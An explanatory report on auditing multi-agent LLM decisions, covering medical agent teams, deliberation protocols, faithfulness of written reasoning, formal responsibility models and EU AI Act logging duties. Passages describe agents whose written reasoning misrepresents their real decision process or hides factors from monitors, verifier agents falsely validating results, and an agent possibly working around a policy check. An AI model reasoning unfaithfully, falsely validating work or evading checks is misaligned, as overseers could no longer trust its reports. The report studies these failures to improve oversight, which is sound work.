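Some of these shares cover only the systems where the failure could occur. For example, the 18.5 per cent comes from 545 cases in which a coordinator decided more than once.

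The figure of 98.4 per cent is less alarming than it looks because it includes any case in which even one agent added no clinical information at one step, and an agent that agrees with a correct diagnosis may well have nothing to add. The figure is still a good reason not to treat three agreeing messages as three separate examinations of the patient.

The auditor also made mistakes. Clinical experts judged 200 steps it had flagged and 200 it had not. They rejected 48 of the flags and found 6 failures it had missed. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it detected 96.5 per cent of failures, but that figure depends on the even split between flagged and unflagged steps. If the auditor flagged 5 steps in every 100, and its flags and passes were wrong as often as in the test, it would find about 3.8 real failures and miss 2.9, a miss rate of more than 40 per cent. The rates for uncommon failures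 could therefore be too low, while those for common ones are probably too high.

### A correct finding that lost the vote

In one case, MedAgents consulted three agents, labelled Radiology, Cardiology and Internal Medicine, on whether the ventricles in a medical image were enlarged. The Radiology agent correctly answered yes, reporting enlargement and a possible mass effect, a sign that something is pressing on the surrounding tissue. The other two described the ventricles as normal. The coordinator noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but answered no because two of the three agents supported that answer.

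A doctor who received only the final answer would not know that any agent had reported an abnormality, or that the coordinator had decided by counting votes. Either fact would be a good reason to look at the image again. In this case the transcript does explain the decision, because it contains both the overruled finding and the rule used to overrule it. The doctor would still need the image to determine which agent was right.

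The coordinator had no special reason to defer to the Radiology agent. All three agents ran on GLM-4.6V, so the Radiology agent had different instructions but no additional training. In another case, about a pelvic scan, the coordinator followed the Radiology agent over two others that disagreed, and the auditor recorded this as a failure too. Both coordinators should have gone back to the image.

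Unanimous answers can also hide problems. Three agents chose the same wrong answer to a cancer staging question, but they used incompatible rules about which lymph nodes count as distant. The coordinator attributed the conflict to differences in terminology. In another case, an agent mistook a white specimen label for a surgical clamp. The agent's first answer was correct, but nobody corrected the description, and the team unanimously chose the wrong answer.

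A transcript can also show a discussion correcting an error. An agent in ReConcile first concluded that flying in a helicopter did not make it harder to place breathing tubes, because success rates did not differ significantly. On review, it noted that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the oesophagus, and it changed to the correct answer. An outsider can check its reason against the helicopter study.

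A correct minority lost in 5.1 per cent of cases, but this figure understates the risk to a dissenter because it includes all the cases in which nobody disagreed. The rate was about 4 per cent in the first round and between 17 and 19 per cent in later ones. Zhu and colleagues also report that coordinators relied on roles in 35.3 per cent of first syntheses and 68.8 per cent of third ones, which they describe as a bias that strengthens over the rounds. But the first-round figure rests on 4,802 checks and the third-round figure on only 96, because most teams had finished by then. The cases that reach a third round are the disputed ones, so differences between the cases may explain the increase better than the discussion does.

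How often coordinators relied on roles also depended heavily on the model. On written questions, they did so in 3.1 per cent of cases with GPT-5.2 and 34.0 per cent with the small model Qwen-3. On images, the rate was 22.6 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 64.4 per cent with GLM-4.6V. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.2's results on images suggest that even capable models have this problem.

### How structured deliberation records dissent

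MedAgents kept the Radiology agent's finding in its history but left it out of the answer. Prakash tries to prevent such omissions with Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), the procedure whose sessions end in a decision packet. DCI has four roles: the Framer defines the problem, the Explorer proposes options, the Challenger looks for weaknesses and the Integrator combines the results. The agents label each message as one of 14 types, such as a proposal, a challenge or an update of the agent's own position.

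Each agent first submits a proposal in private, so that the others cannot influence it. The system merges similar proposals into at most five options, which the agents then support, attack and revise. They cut the list to at most three finalists and score each one against agreed criteria. Before adding up the scores, the system multiplies each by the agent's confidence, the strength of its evidence and the relevance of its role. A less confident agent therefore has less influence, even if it is right.

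The session ends if one option leads clearly, if a majority backs it or if no fatal objection remains. Otherwise the agents hold a second round. If that does not settle the matter, a series of fallback rules determines the winner, starting with which option wins the most pairwise comparisons. The system then writes the decision packet, including the minority report.

Prakash tested DCI on ten tasks in software design, ten in policy and five in each of five other groups, including routine decisions. A model scored the results without being shown which system had produced them. The single agent scored 0.60 points higher than DCI overall (margin of error 0.15 to 1.06), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Two other judge models also ranked the single agent higher on a sample of 20 outputs.

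DCI did best on tasks that required combining partial information, where it scored 9.56 and the single agent scored 9.25. On routine tasks, it scored 5.39 and the single agent scored 7.88. DCI beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points on the 40 tasks that were not routine. But removing the roles, the message types or the rules for reaching a decision did not significantly change its score, so the study does not show which part of the structure helps.

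An institution might accept DCI's lower quality and far higher cost to get a record that lets an outsider challenge the decision, but whether the record is worth it depends on what the minority reports contain.

### Real disagreement or a completed form

DCI produced a minority report in 98 per cent of its sessions, but this is weak evidence that the agents disagreed, because the function that closes a session in Prakash's pseudocode always builds one, whether or not the agents have converged. The fallback rules chose the winner in 51 per cent of sessions, so at least 47 per cent of sessions converged normally and still produced a report. Some of those reports may contain real dissent, because an option can win with a majority while one agent still objects.

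Minority reports appeared in 98 per cent of the 45 sessions, or 44 of them, so at least four of the five routine tasks produced one, although each task had a clear correct approach. Prakash found in the session logs that agents had generated "artificial tensions" on these tasks. An auditor who saw minority reports in nearly every file would soon learn to ignore them.

The single agent's lack of minority reports means little, since there were no other agents to outvote it. It produced more criticism than DCI, listing an average of 7.3 objections and 10.5 risks per task, compared with 3.8 and 4.3 for DCI. A bank that only wants to know what could go wrong with a loan may therefore get a longer list from one agent. But an auditor can learn from a minority report that an agent examined the case and reached another conclusion.

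Instructions can easily make agents appear to disagree. In the experiments in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents that faced forced opposition reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0 per cent of cases but changed their chosen option in only 7.7 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent without forced opposition. Using models from different families also changed what agents wrote but not which option they chose. The paper recommends giving agents different information or tools instead, though it did not test this directly.

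A minority report can also leave out real disagreement. Prakash warns that even an agent assigned to challenge the others may soften its objections from one round to the next. An objection that was clear in the first private proposals could disappear by the end of the session.

A bank could test for both problems. It could run the procedure on applications with no known defect and see whether the minority report stays empty. It could also compare each report with the agents' private proposals to find objections that were dropped. Specific objections are better evidence that an agent checked the application. An agent told to be critical could write "affordability remains a concern" about any application, but it could hardly write that the payslip shows €3,200 and the file €5,200 without opening both. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends preserving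 disagreement and checking evidence, but warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy. A minority report that the software fills in automatically would be an example of superficial monitoring.

### When the checking fails

Many designs include an agent that verifies the result, and its approval may be the part of the transcript that most reassures an outsider. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how often that step goes wrong, using 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven multi-agent systems. They developed a list of failure types by closely analysing 150 traces, and the human annotators agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled the larger set, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

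Verification failures made up 23.5 per cent of all labelled failures. The figure is not the rate at which verifiers miss wrong results, because the total also includes failures unrelated to checking, such as an agent not asking for clarification.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to agents that investigate faults and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, an agent wrongly validated a result in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 per cent with a second model, and 94 and 50 per cent with a third. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a check that approves a wrong final result is itself wrong. But with the third model, half of the successful runs also contained a faulty validation, so an auditor who reviewed only failed runs would miss many bad checks.

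A correct check can also have no effect on the decision. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls this "detection without consequence" and lists it as a separate type of failure. The coordinator that noticed the disagreement about the ventricles and then counted votes is a close example. Transcripts are well suited to exposing this failure because they contain both the warning and the decision it did not change.

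### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Even a complete and consistent transcript may give the wrong reasons for the decision. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe directly, so they look for behaviour that the stated reasons cannot explain.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several such signs. A model may answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably served to justify an answer the model already favoured. A model may also switch to an answer the prompt hints at and then construct reasons for it. Models trained to reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so. According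 to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier test of three reasoning models had a similar result, though it used only exam questions and one type of hint.

These experiments tested single models, and *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) notes that earlier research on the faithfulness of reasoning did not cover multi-agent settings. But another agent's answer in a debate works much like a hint in a prompt, so there is reason to expect the same problem there.

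Batra and colleagues provide more direct evidence by checking which answer an agent favoured after it had read a peer's message but before it wrote its own. With Qwen3.5-9B, all the changes that debate produced on questions of verifiable knowledge were already fixed at that point, as were 75 to 78 per cent of those on ethical frameworks and moral trade-offs. The justification the agent then wrote could not have caused the changes that were already fixed.

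A justification written after the decision can still be accurate. A policy agent might read that the payslip shows €3,200, change its verdict at once, and then correctly cite the payslip as its reason. The finding shows only that the agent had already decided when it wrote its argument, so an auditor needs other evidence to know whether the stated reason is accurate.

An agent may also come to favour a different answer without writing it down. Batra and colleagues found that, on public policy and moral trade-offs, the answers agents favoured internally changed by 15 to 20 points more than the answers they wrote. A minority report compiled from the written messages could therefore attribute a view to an agent that no longer favours it.

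*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that agents may adopt a peer's answer while their reasoning stays different or becomes vaguer. In the extreme case, an agent gives an answer with no reasoning. The study also tested requiring each agent to agree or disagree explicitly with every claim its peers had made, and to explain why. This made the agents' explanations more similar, but partly because agents had to repeat a claim's vocabulary to respond to it, so similar wording is poor evidence that two agents reasoned alike.

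This matters when agents exchange written justifications, because each agent may treat the others' justifications as evidence. Suppose the policy agent refuses a loan because two other agents have refused it, but writes that the applicant's spending is too high. The review agent may then count her spending as another reason to refuse. If the applicant is given that reason, she may work for months to reduce her expenses when the real obstacle was her recorded income.

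### What an unfaithful transcript can still reveal

One reply is that an outsider often does not need to know what caused an answer. A doctor needs only the finding about the ventricles, the coordinator's response and the image to establish that the coordinator overlooked the finding. Similarly, a reader can see that the three agents stated incompatible staging rules, whether or not those statements reflect how the model reached its answers.

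In a case about surgical complications, a coordinator chose one wrong answer in the first round and a different wrong answer in the second, although the agents cited the same study results both times. A hospital would not need to know what happened inside the model to ask the system's operator to explain the change, and it could refuse to rely on the result until the operator did.

This reply is convincing for questions about what the agents wrote and what they left unanswered. It is weaker when the explanation has to be true, as when a bank tells an applicant why it refused her. Some influences also leave no contradiction in the transcript. *Lie to Me* cites research showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because it leaves key factors out of its reasoning. All such checks also assume that the transcript is complete and that no agent has falsified it.

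These studies have also not tested whether access to a transcript helps anyone. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the votes, the dissenting reasons and the unresolved contradictions, but their clinical experts judged whether failures had occurred, not whether seeing this information would improve a doctor's decision. In the loan case, a transcript could show that the income agent reported €3,200 before the bank paid out and that no other agent replied, but it could not reliably show why none did.

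## Who is responsible when several agents decide

Suppose the record of the loan decision is complete and undisputed. Three agents approved the €60,000 payment, the borrower cannot afford it, and an investigator has to decide who is responsible. Some researchers argue that in a well-designed group, several agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Others argue that each additional contributor makes responsibility harder to assign. The dispute is about accountability, and the evidence consists of proofs, arguments and simulations, none of which measure how many wrong decisions a review catches.

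### Who could have prevented the harm

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) count an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. The definition builds on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969 and gave counterexamples to it.

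In one example, three factories stand beside three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in A or C. If two factories choose the same lake, the fish in it die. When all three choose at the same moment, no factory can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other two might both choose the lake they share. So if fish die, no factory is responsible, an outcome called a responsibility gap.

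If the factories choose in turn, responsibility depends on the earlier choices. Suppose factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks B. Factory 3 can save all the fish by picking C, so it is responsible if it picks A. But if factory 2 picks C, either choice by factory 3 kills fish, so factory 3 is not responsible. Factory 2 is not responsible either, because factory 3 could still have killed the fish in A if factory 2 had picked B. Four of the six harmful endings have a gap like this, where no factory is responsible. The gap disappears if one company controls factories 2 and 3, since that company can always fit its two choices around factory 1's. It remains if one company controls factories 1 and 2 instead.

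### Making several agents responsible

A process has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with six factories that take turns dumping waste into lakes. The fish in a lake die only if it receives four loads. One AI agent that controls all six factories can always spread the waste evenly, so it alone is responsible if fish die. If three agents control two factories each, two of them are responsible for any harm. Two agents are also both responsible if one controls the first three factories and the other controls the last three, because either can spread its own three loads evenly and keep every lake below four.

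Their first theorem generalises this by showing that if some division of the decisions gives k-oversight, then some division among only k agents does too. Their second theorem gives a fast method for finding such a division or showing that none exists.

The method works backwards from the harm. For each point in the process, it counts how many avoidable wrong steps remain before nobody can prevent the harm. If the count at the start is two, the designer gives one agent every decision at points with a count of two, and another agent every decision at points with a count of one. The process can reach the harm only if the count falls from two to one and then from one to zero. Each agent controls one of those steps and can refuse to take it, so each could have prevented the harm. If the count at the start is below k, no way of dividing the decisions among agents gives k-oversight.

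The theorems assume agents act one at a time and can take everything done so far into account. They also assume the designer knows every possible step, has defined the harm in advance and can assign any decision to any agent. A small approval process might meet these conditions, but a group of agents that chooses its own tools and subtasks probably would not.

Mohsen and Naumov present k-oversight as protection against unreliable agents, and against a single rogue agent when k is two. But the definition requires only that each agent could have stopped the harm, not that it was likely to. Three copies of one model, each with a veto, would count as three responsible agents even if they all failed to notice that the same payslip had been misread.

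### One loan under different decision rules

Naumov and Tao apply the same definition to simultaneous votes in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025). Suppose the three loan agents vote without seeing one another's verdicts, and the majority decides. No agent could have changed a 3–0 approval alone, but either approving agent could have reversed a 2–1 approval by switching. Even in the 2–1 case, neither counts as responsible, because no single vote could have guaranteed a refusal whatever the others did.

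If all three agents must approve, each could have stopped a bad loan, so all three are responsible for it. But no agent could have guaranteed an approval, so none is responsible if the bank refuses a good applicant. Naumov and Tao find the same imbalance in the rule for launching American nuclear missiles, which requires the president's order and two officers turning keys at once. All three people are responsible for a launch, but none is responsible if no launch takes place.

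The table shows how many parties are responsible for each kind of mistake when the agents vote simultaneously.

| Decision rule | Bad loan approved | Good loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 1 | 1 |
| Three agents, majority decides | 0 | 0 |
| Three agents, all must approve | 3 | 0 |
| Three agents, one approval is enough | 0 | 3 |
| A loan officer decides or leaves it to a majority vote of three agents | 1 | 1 |

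Three agents can therefore leave anywhere from zero to three parties responsible, depending on the rule. The last row adapts an example in which a dean may settle a question or pass it to a committee. The committee members are never responsible, but the dean always is, since the dean could have decided either way. Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows what has happened so far, a process can avoid responsibility gaps for both outcomes only if every path gives some agent, at some point, the power to decide either way. They call this an "elected dictatorship". A bank that wants someone responsible for both bad loans and wrongful refusals would have to give someone the final say in every case.

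Voting in turn can also change who is responsible. If the agents see the earlier votes before casting their own, a 3–0 approval still leaves nobody responsible. But if the first agent refuses and the other two approve, those two are both responsible, because each could have secured a refusal when its turn came. Mohsen and Naumov's method would divide the three votes between two agents. One agent casts the first vote and, if that vote is a refusal, the second as well. The other agent casts the remaining votes. Either agent can then secure a refusal alone, so both are responsible for any bad loan, even though the process has one fewer agent.

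An agent's knowledge can also matter. Naumov and Tao discuss a man who draws the wrong one of two straws. He could have drawn the other, but had no way of knowing which was which. When information is incomplete, they therefore hold an agent responsible only if it knew how to avoid the outcome. If a bank counts only bad loans as harm, every agent with a veto knows how to avoid it, by refusing everyone. If wrongful refusals also count, an agent that can open the payslip knows which decision is right, but one that sees only the figure of €5,200 does not. Under this stricter test, responsibility depends on access to evidence as well as on the voting rule.

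People may deserve blame even when there is a formal gap. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three voters who unanimously decide to kill a cat. None of the voters is responsible under Mohsen and Naumov's definition, but the two researchers accept that most people would blame all three. Another definition, best-effort responsibility, fits that intuition because each voter could have cast the vote most likely to save the cat. Similarly, a bank's supervisor could ask every member of a human credit committee to justify their vote, even if no single vote decided the case.

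### The problem of many hands

The main argument on the other side is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. His article *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) adds that contributors become less likely to see their own part in the harm, and others become less likely to hold them responsible.

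Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* describes the four barriers to accountability she identified: many hands, the excuse that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. All four could arise in the loan case. Several teams built the agents, the scanning team might call misread digits inevitable, the branch might blame "the AI", and the supplier's contract might exclude liability.

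Naumov, who co-wrote the paper on k-oversight, had earlier treated having multiple responsible agents as a defect. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame". If the American president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, and each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao prove that when two agents decide in turn, the only way to avoid such overlap is to let one of them dictate the result.

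Both views can be right, because they concern different moments. Having three agents that can each stop a payment helps before it is made, but afterwards the people behind each agent can say that someone else should have stopped it. That excuse is harder to use when the supervisory body asks each team what its own agent was supposed to check, rather than only why the loan failed.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* argues that AI agents make the problem worse because the decision emerges from a chain of delegated tasks rather than at a single point, the evidence is scattered among the agents, and it becomes unclear who had the authority to decide. This argument is based on an analysis of system designs, not on tests of running systems. It also concerns agents that divide up and delegate work as they go, so agents with fixed roles and a fixed list of permitted actions, like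 the three in the loan example, may have only some of these problems.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves individuals without responsibility. Thompson does not think the problem hopeless either, and his 2014 article recommends describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but much easier to say who skipped a usual safety precaution at the well. For the loan, "the bank lent irresponsibly" is too broad to identify anyone in particular, but "no step compared the extracted income with the payslip" points to whoever designed and approved the process. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. A manager need not have foreseen this particular error, but a competent one would expect scanning software to misread some figures.

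### Whether an agent's responsibility is accountability

Naumov and Tao note that researchers use "responsibility gap" in two senses. In the first, the party that caused the harm lacks moral agency, as a young child or an AI system may. In the second, the decision process leaves no single party responsible. Their theorems cover only the second, so a process can have no gap in that sense even if every responsible party in it is a piece of software.

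In the factory example with three factories, the responsible party may be a company, which a court can fine. In the version with six, a single multinational owns all the factories and AI agents make the choices. Replacing one agent with three raises the number of responsible agents from one to two, but a court can still fine only one company, and the people who lost their fish have nobody new to question.

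Thompson's 2014 article distinguishes responsibility, which means having contributed to an outcome, from accountability, which means having to answer for it or face sanctions. The formal definition does not make this distinction. A review agent with a veto may be responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense without being accountable in Bovens's sense.

Penalising software agents might help a bank control them, but someone at the bank would still have to decide which behaviour to penalise and answer to the borrower. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated up to 100 agents under a system that traces harmful group behaviour and then penalises agents or adjusts their objectives. He reports that these interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90 per cent of the configurations he tested.

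### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Putting a person in the process so that someone can answer for software's decisions risks blaming that person for failures they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, described this risk in a 2019 article on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish also emphasises how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

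Suppose a loan officer has two minutes per file, sees a summary with three approvals and must click to release the payment. Under Mohsen and Naumov's definition, she is responsible for every bad loan because she could have refused to click. The definition does not account for her two-minute limit, the missing payslip or a manager who complains about delays. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could also have blocked every dangerous command, yet they approved most of them.

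Thompson's criteria are fairer to her. He holds people responsible for what they cause, unless they acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. He also warns that punishing people who are not responsible undermines the incentives that accountability should create. Loan officers who expect blame whatever they do have little reason to check files more carefully and good reason to refuse borderline applicants.

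A human approver makes the process more accountable only if she has the time, information and authority to refuse. Otherwise, whoever is holding the process to account should question the people who designed her job.

### A named person for each agent and veto

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose assigning these roles in advance. The three work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, though they write in their own names and do not claim that the bank uses their design. A register lists each agent's version, purpose and owner, and a separate table sets out which actions each agent may take. The business unit owns the agents and what happens to customers. A risk function sets policy and challenges the figures, and internal audit checks both. The board and senior managers remain accountable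 for the policy as a whole.

In the loan example, the head of consumer lending might own the income agent and answer for its use of unverified scans. A risk manager might own the review agent's veto and answer for the rule that lets that agent pass a file without opening the payslip. Neither needs to have seen this application. Each answers for a decision they actually made about how the agents work, which reduces the danger Elish describes.

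De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring employees' skill before automation and then testing them regularly on realistic cases, so that the human role does not become a formality. Employees who oversee agents would also have to complete a minimum amount of practice and renew their certification. They argue that a credit analyst who has not judged an application for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent.

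They prefer assigned roles partly because responsibility gaps can be hard to find. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) proves that checking whether a process is free of gaps belongs to a class of problems for which no efficient general method is known. Mohsen and Naumov's fast method instead checks whether someone could reassign the decisions to achieve k-oversight. It also needs a complete map of the process, and even six factories with two options each produce 64 endings. A bank can check a fixed process with three agents by hand, but probably not one with hundreds of agents that delegate work to each other.

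### When every agent complies and the outcome discriminates

Naming an owner for each agent is not enough if the harm appears only in the combined result. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe two equally creditworthy groups of loan applicants, one of which has short or sparse credit histories ("thin files"), so the bank's estimates for its members are less certain. Each agent lowers an applicant's score in proportion to that uncertainty. Each agent also passes a local check that it treats applicants with the same adjusted score alike.

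With the starting values, an applicant with a true score of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.30 loses 0.09 and scores 0.41. An equally creditworthy applicant with an uncertainty of 0.65 loses 0.195 and scores 0.305. If the cut-off were 0.35, the agent would approve the first and refuse the second. It would still pass its check, because the adjusted scores differ.

The simulation used 200 scoring components, which were simple formulas, not language models. All the components responded to a shared signal about losses by becoming more cautious over time. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, yet no component ever failed its local check. The size of the gap is weak evidence about real banks, because the simulation was set up to make the components increasingly cautious. But the result shows that a system can discriminate severely even when all 200 components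 pass their local checks.

If each of the 200 components had its own human owner, every owner could truthfully report that their component had followed the rules. It's also unlikely that any one component would count as responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense, because a single component among 200 has little influence on the overall gap.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore also make someone accountable for monitoring the combined result. In a second version of the simulation, a monitor restricted the most cautious components and corrected the rest whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, which held the gap at 5.2 points. The simulated monitor knew the true gap immediately and faced no delays or costs, so a real one would do worse. But if a bank has made its chief risk officer accountable for such a monitor, a regulator can ask her why the gap reached 41 points, and it would not be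 enough for her to answer that every agent passed its check.

This is close to what Thompson recommends for governments. After a failure, he would appoint specific people to monitor and correct the organisation's structure, so that others know whom to blame if they neglect this duty. He concedes the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused by having too many, though the new people's duties would be more precisely defined. The Santander proposal allows the accountable party to be either the chief risk officer or a risk committee. If a bank chose the committee and let it decide by majority vote, it would again be hard to tell who was responsible.

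## What an audit trail must contain: legal duties and technical designs

The owner of a loan system can answer for a particular loan only if a record shows how the agents handled it. An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered log from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision and identify who or what contributed to it. European law will require parts of such a trail for lending software, and engineers have proposed designs for the rest. Their work mainly concerns accountability. A log does not prevent bad loans, though it can help a bank find out why its reviewer missed one.

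### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The draft Act put software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness in this group, as Global Relay noted, and the final Act kept it there, listed in Annex III. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

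Under the Act, a system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A bank that builds its own loan agents is both, while one that buys them is usually only the deployer.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. It must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market and the deployer monitor it in use. The Act does not list the events that credit systems must record. It has such a list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced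 a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws can change this minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months looks too short for a four-year loan, because the borrower may first miss a repayment after that. Banks subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documents that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. But a software supplier that is not a bank might delete its part of the log after six months and claim to have complied.

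The Act also requires human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, including overriding the system's output and stopping it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve each loan, and Article 14 doesn't require a record of what the overseers did. Article 14 does require two natural persons to check remote biometric identifications, with some exceptions for policing and border control, so an AI agent could not serve as the second checker.

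### What the borrower can ask for

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that it must also let people challenge the decision effectively. This reading is demanding because a bank, for example, would have to show a customer the income figure it used so that she could challenge it.

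It is unclear whether this right already applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a postponement of Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right is in force. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, section 1, so a bank could argue that no system has that status until December 2027.

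For consumer loans, the question may matter little, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a directive on consumer credit has its own rule. Member states must apply that directive from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the customer can request human intervention. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that she can then get a clear explanation, express her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the credit decision.

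The directive also affects who pays for a misread payslip. A lender may not later cancel or change the agreement to the borrower's detriment because it carried out the assessment incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. To show whether the customer submitted a false payslip or its own software misread a true one, the bank needs the original scan, not just the extracted figure of €5,200.

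### Do agents' messages count as events?

None of these provisions mentions messages between agents, so a duty to keep them has to come from the purposes in Article 12. The argument for such a duty is strongest when an agent raises an objection. If the income agent writes that the payslip reads €3,200 and the system pays out anyway, the message is direct evidence of a fault that the deployer should want to monitor. It is harder to argue that the law covers every message in which one agent agrees with another.

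A provider could reply that Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that logging the inputs and the final decision is enough. It could add that the relevant risks are those to health, safety or fundamental rights, which one unaffordable loan may not involve. A pattern of discriminatory refusals would more plausibly involve them. The retention rules cover logs that the system generates automatically, so they would not apply to messages that the designer chose not to log. The supervisor would then have to argue that the design itself broke Article 12.

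Guidance goes further but is not binding. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, their authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of a model with its context and tracking data versions. A bank that followed both would have much of the record it needs, but might still lack the agents' objections.

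A forthcoming international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may help. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage. ISO has since listed its standard as "under publication". The published summary does not mention agents, so a bank shouldn't count on the standard to specify which messages to keep.

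### Five conditions for an audit

According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an auditor needs to establish five things to reach a sound verdict: what the action was, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how far the record can be trusted. Each depends on a separate condition. The examples below show these conditions failing in the loan case.

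| Condition | Auditor's question | How the loan's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that an agent opened a document, but not which one |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows the approval, but not an earlier attempt that the reviewer blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rule? | It does not show whether anyone compared the income with the payslip |
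| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It shows the review agent's approval, but not who set its task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

A log that includes every action can still be of little use if it leaves out necessary details. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that a log records and the share of necessary details that it preserves for each one. If the agents made ten tool calls on the loan, and the log lists all ten but stores only three of the six details an auditor needs about each, it covers 100 per cent of the actions but only 50 per cent of the details.

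Context matters because the same final action can have different histories. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a modified version. An auditor who sees only the email that went out can't tell whether the agent corrected a fault or found a way around the check. Nian and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a step missing from the log didn't happen or wasn't recorded. Loan software can reduce this ambiguity by writing "no objection" when an agent has none instead of leaving the field empty.

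Policy checkability has the most exact definition. A program compares the log with a rule and returns one of three results: the action complied, it violated the rule, or compliance is undecidable from the log. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is always "undecidable" if a detail that the rule requires is missing from every step that could have supplied it. For example, a bank might require agents to compare each income figure with its source before payment. If no log entry has a field for the result of that comparison, the bank can't check compliance for any loan, even with millions of other entries. They acknowledge that the proof is simple, but designers can apply it by writing down the rules, listing the details needed to check each one, and then designing the log.

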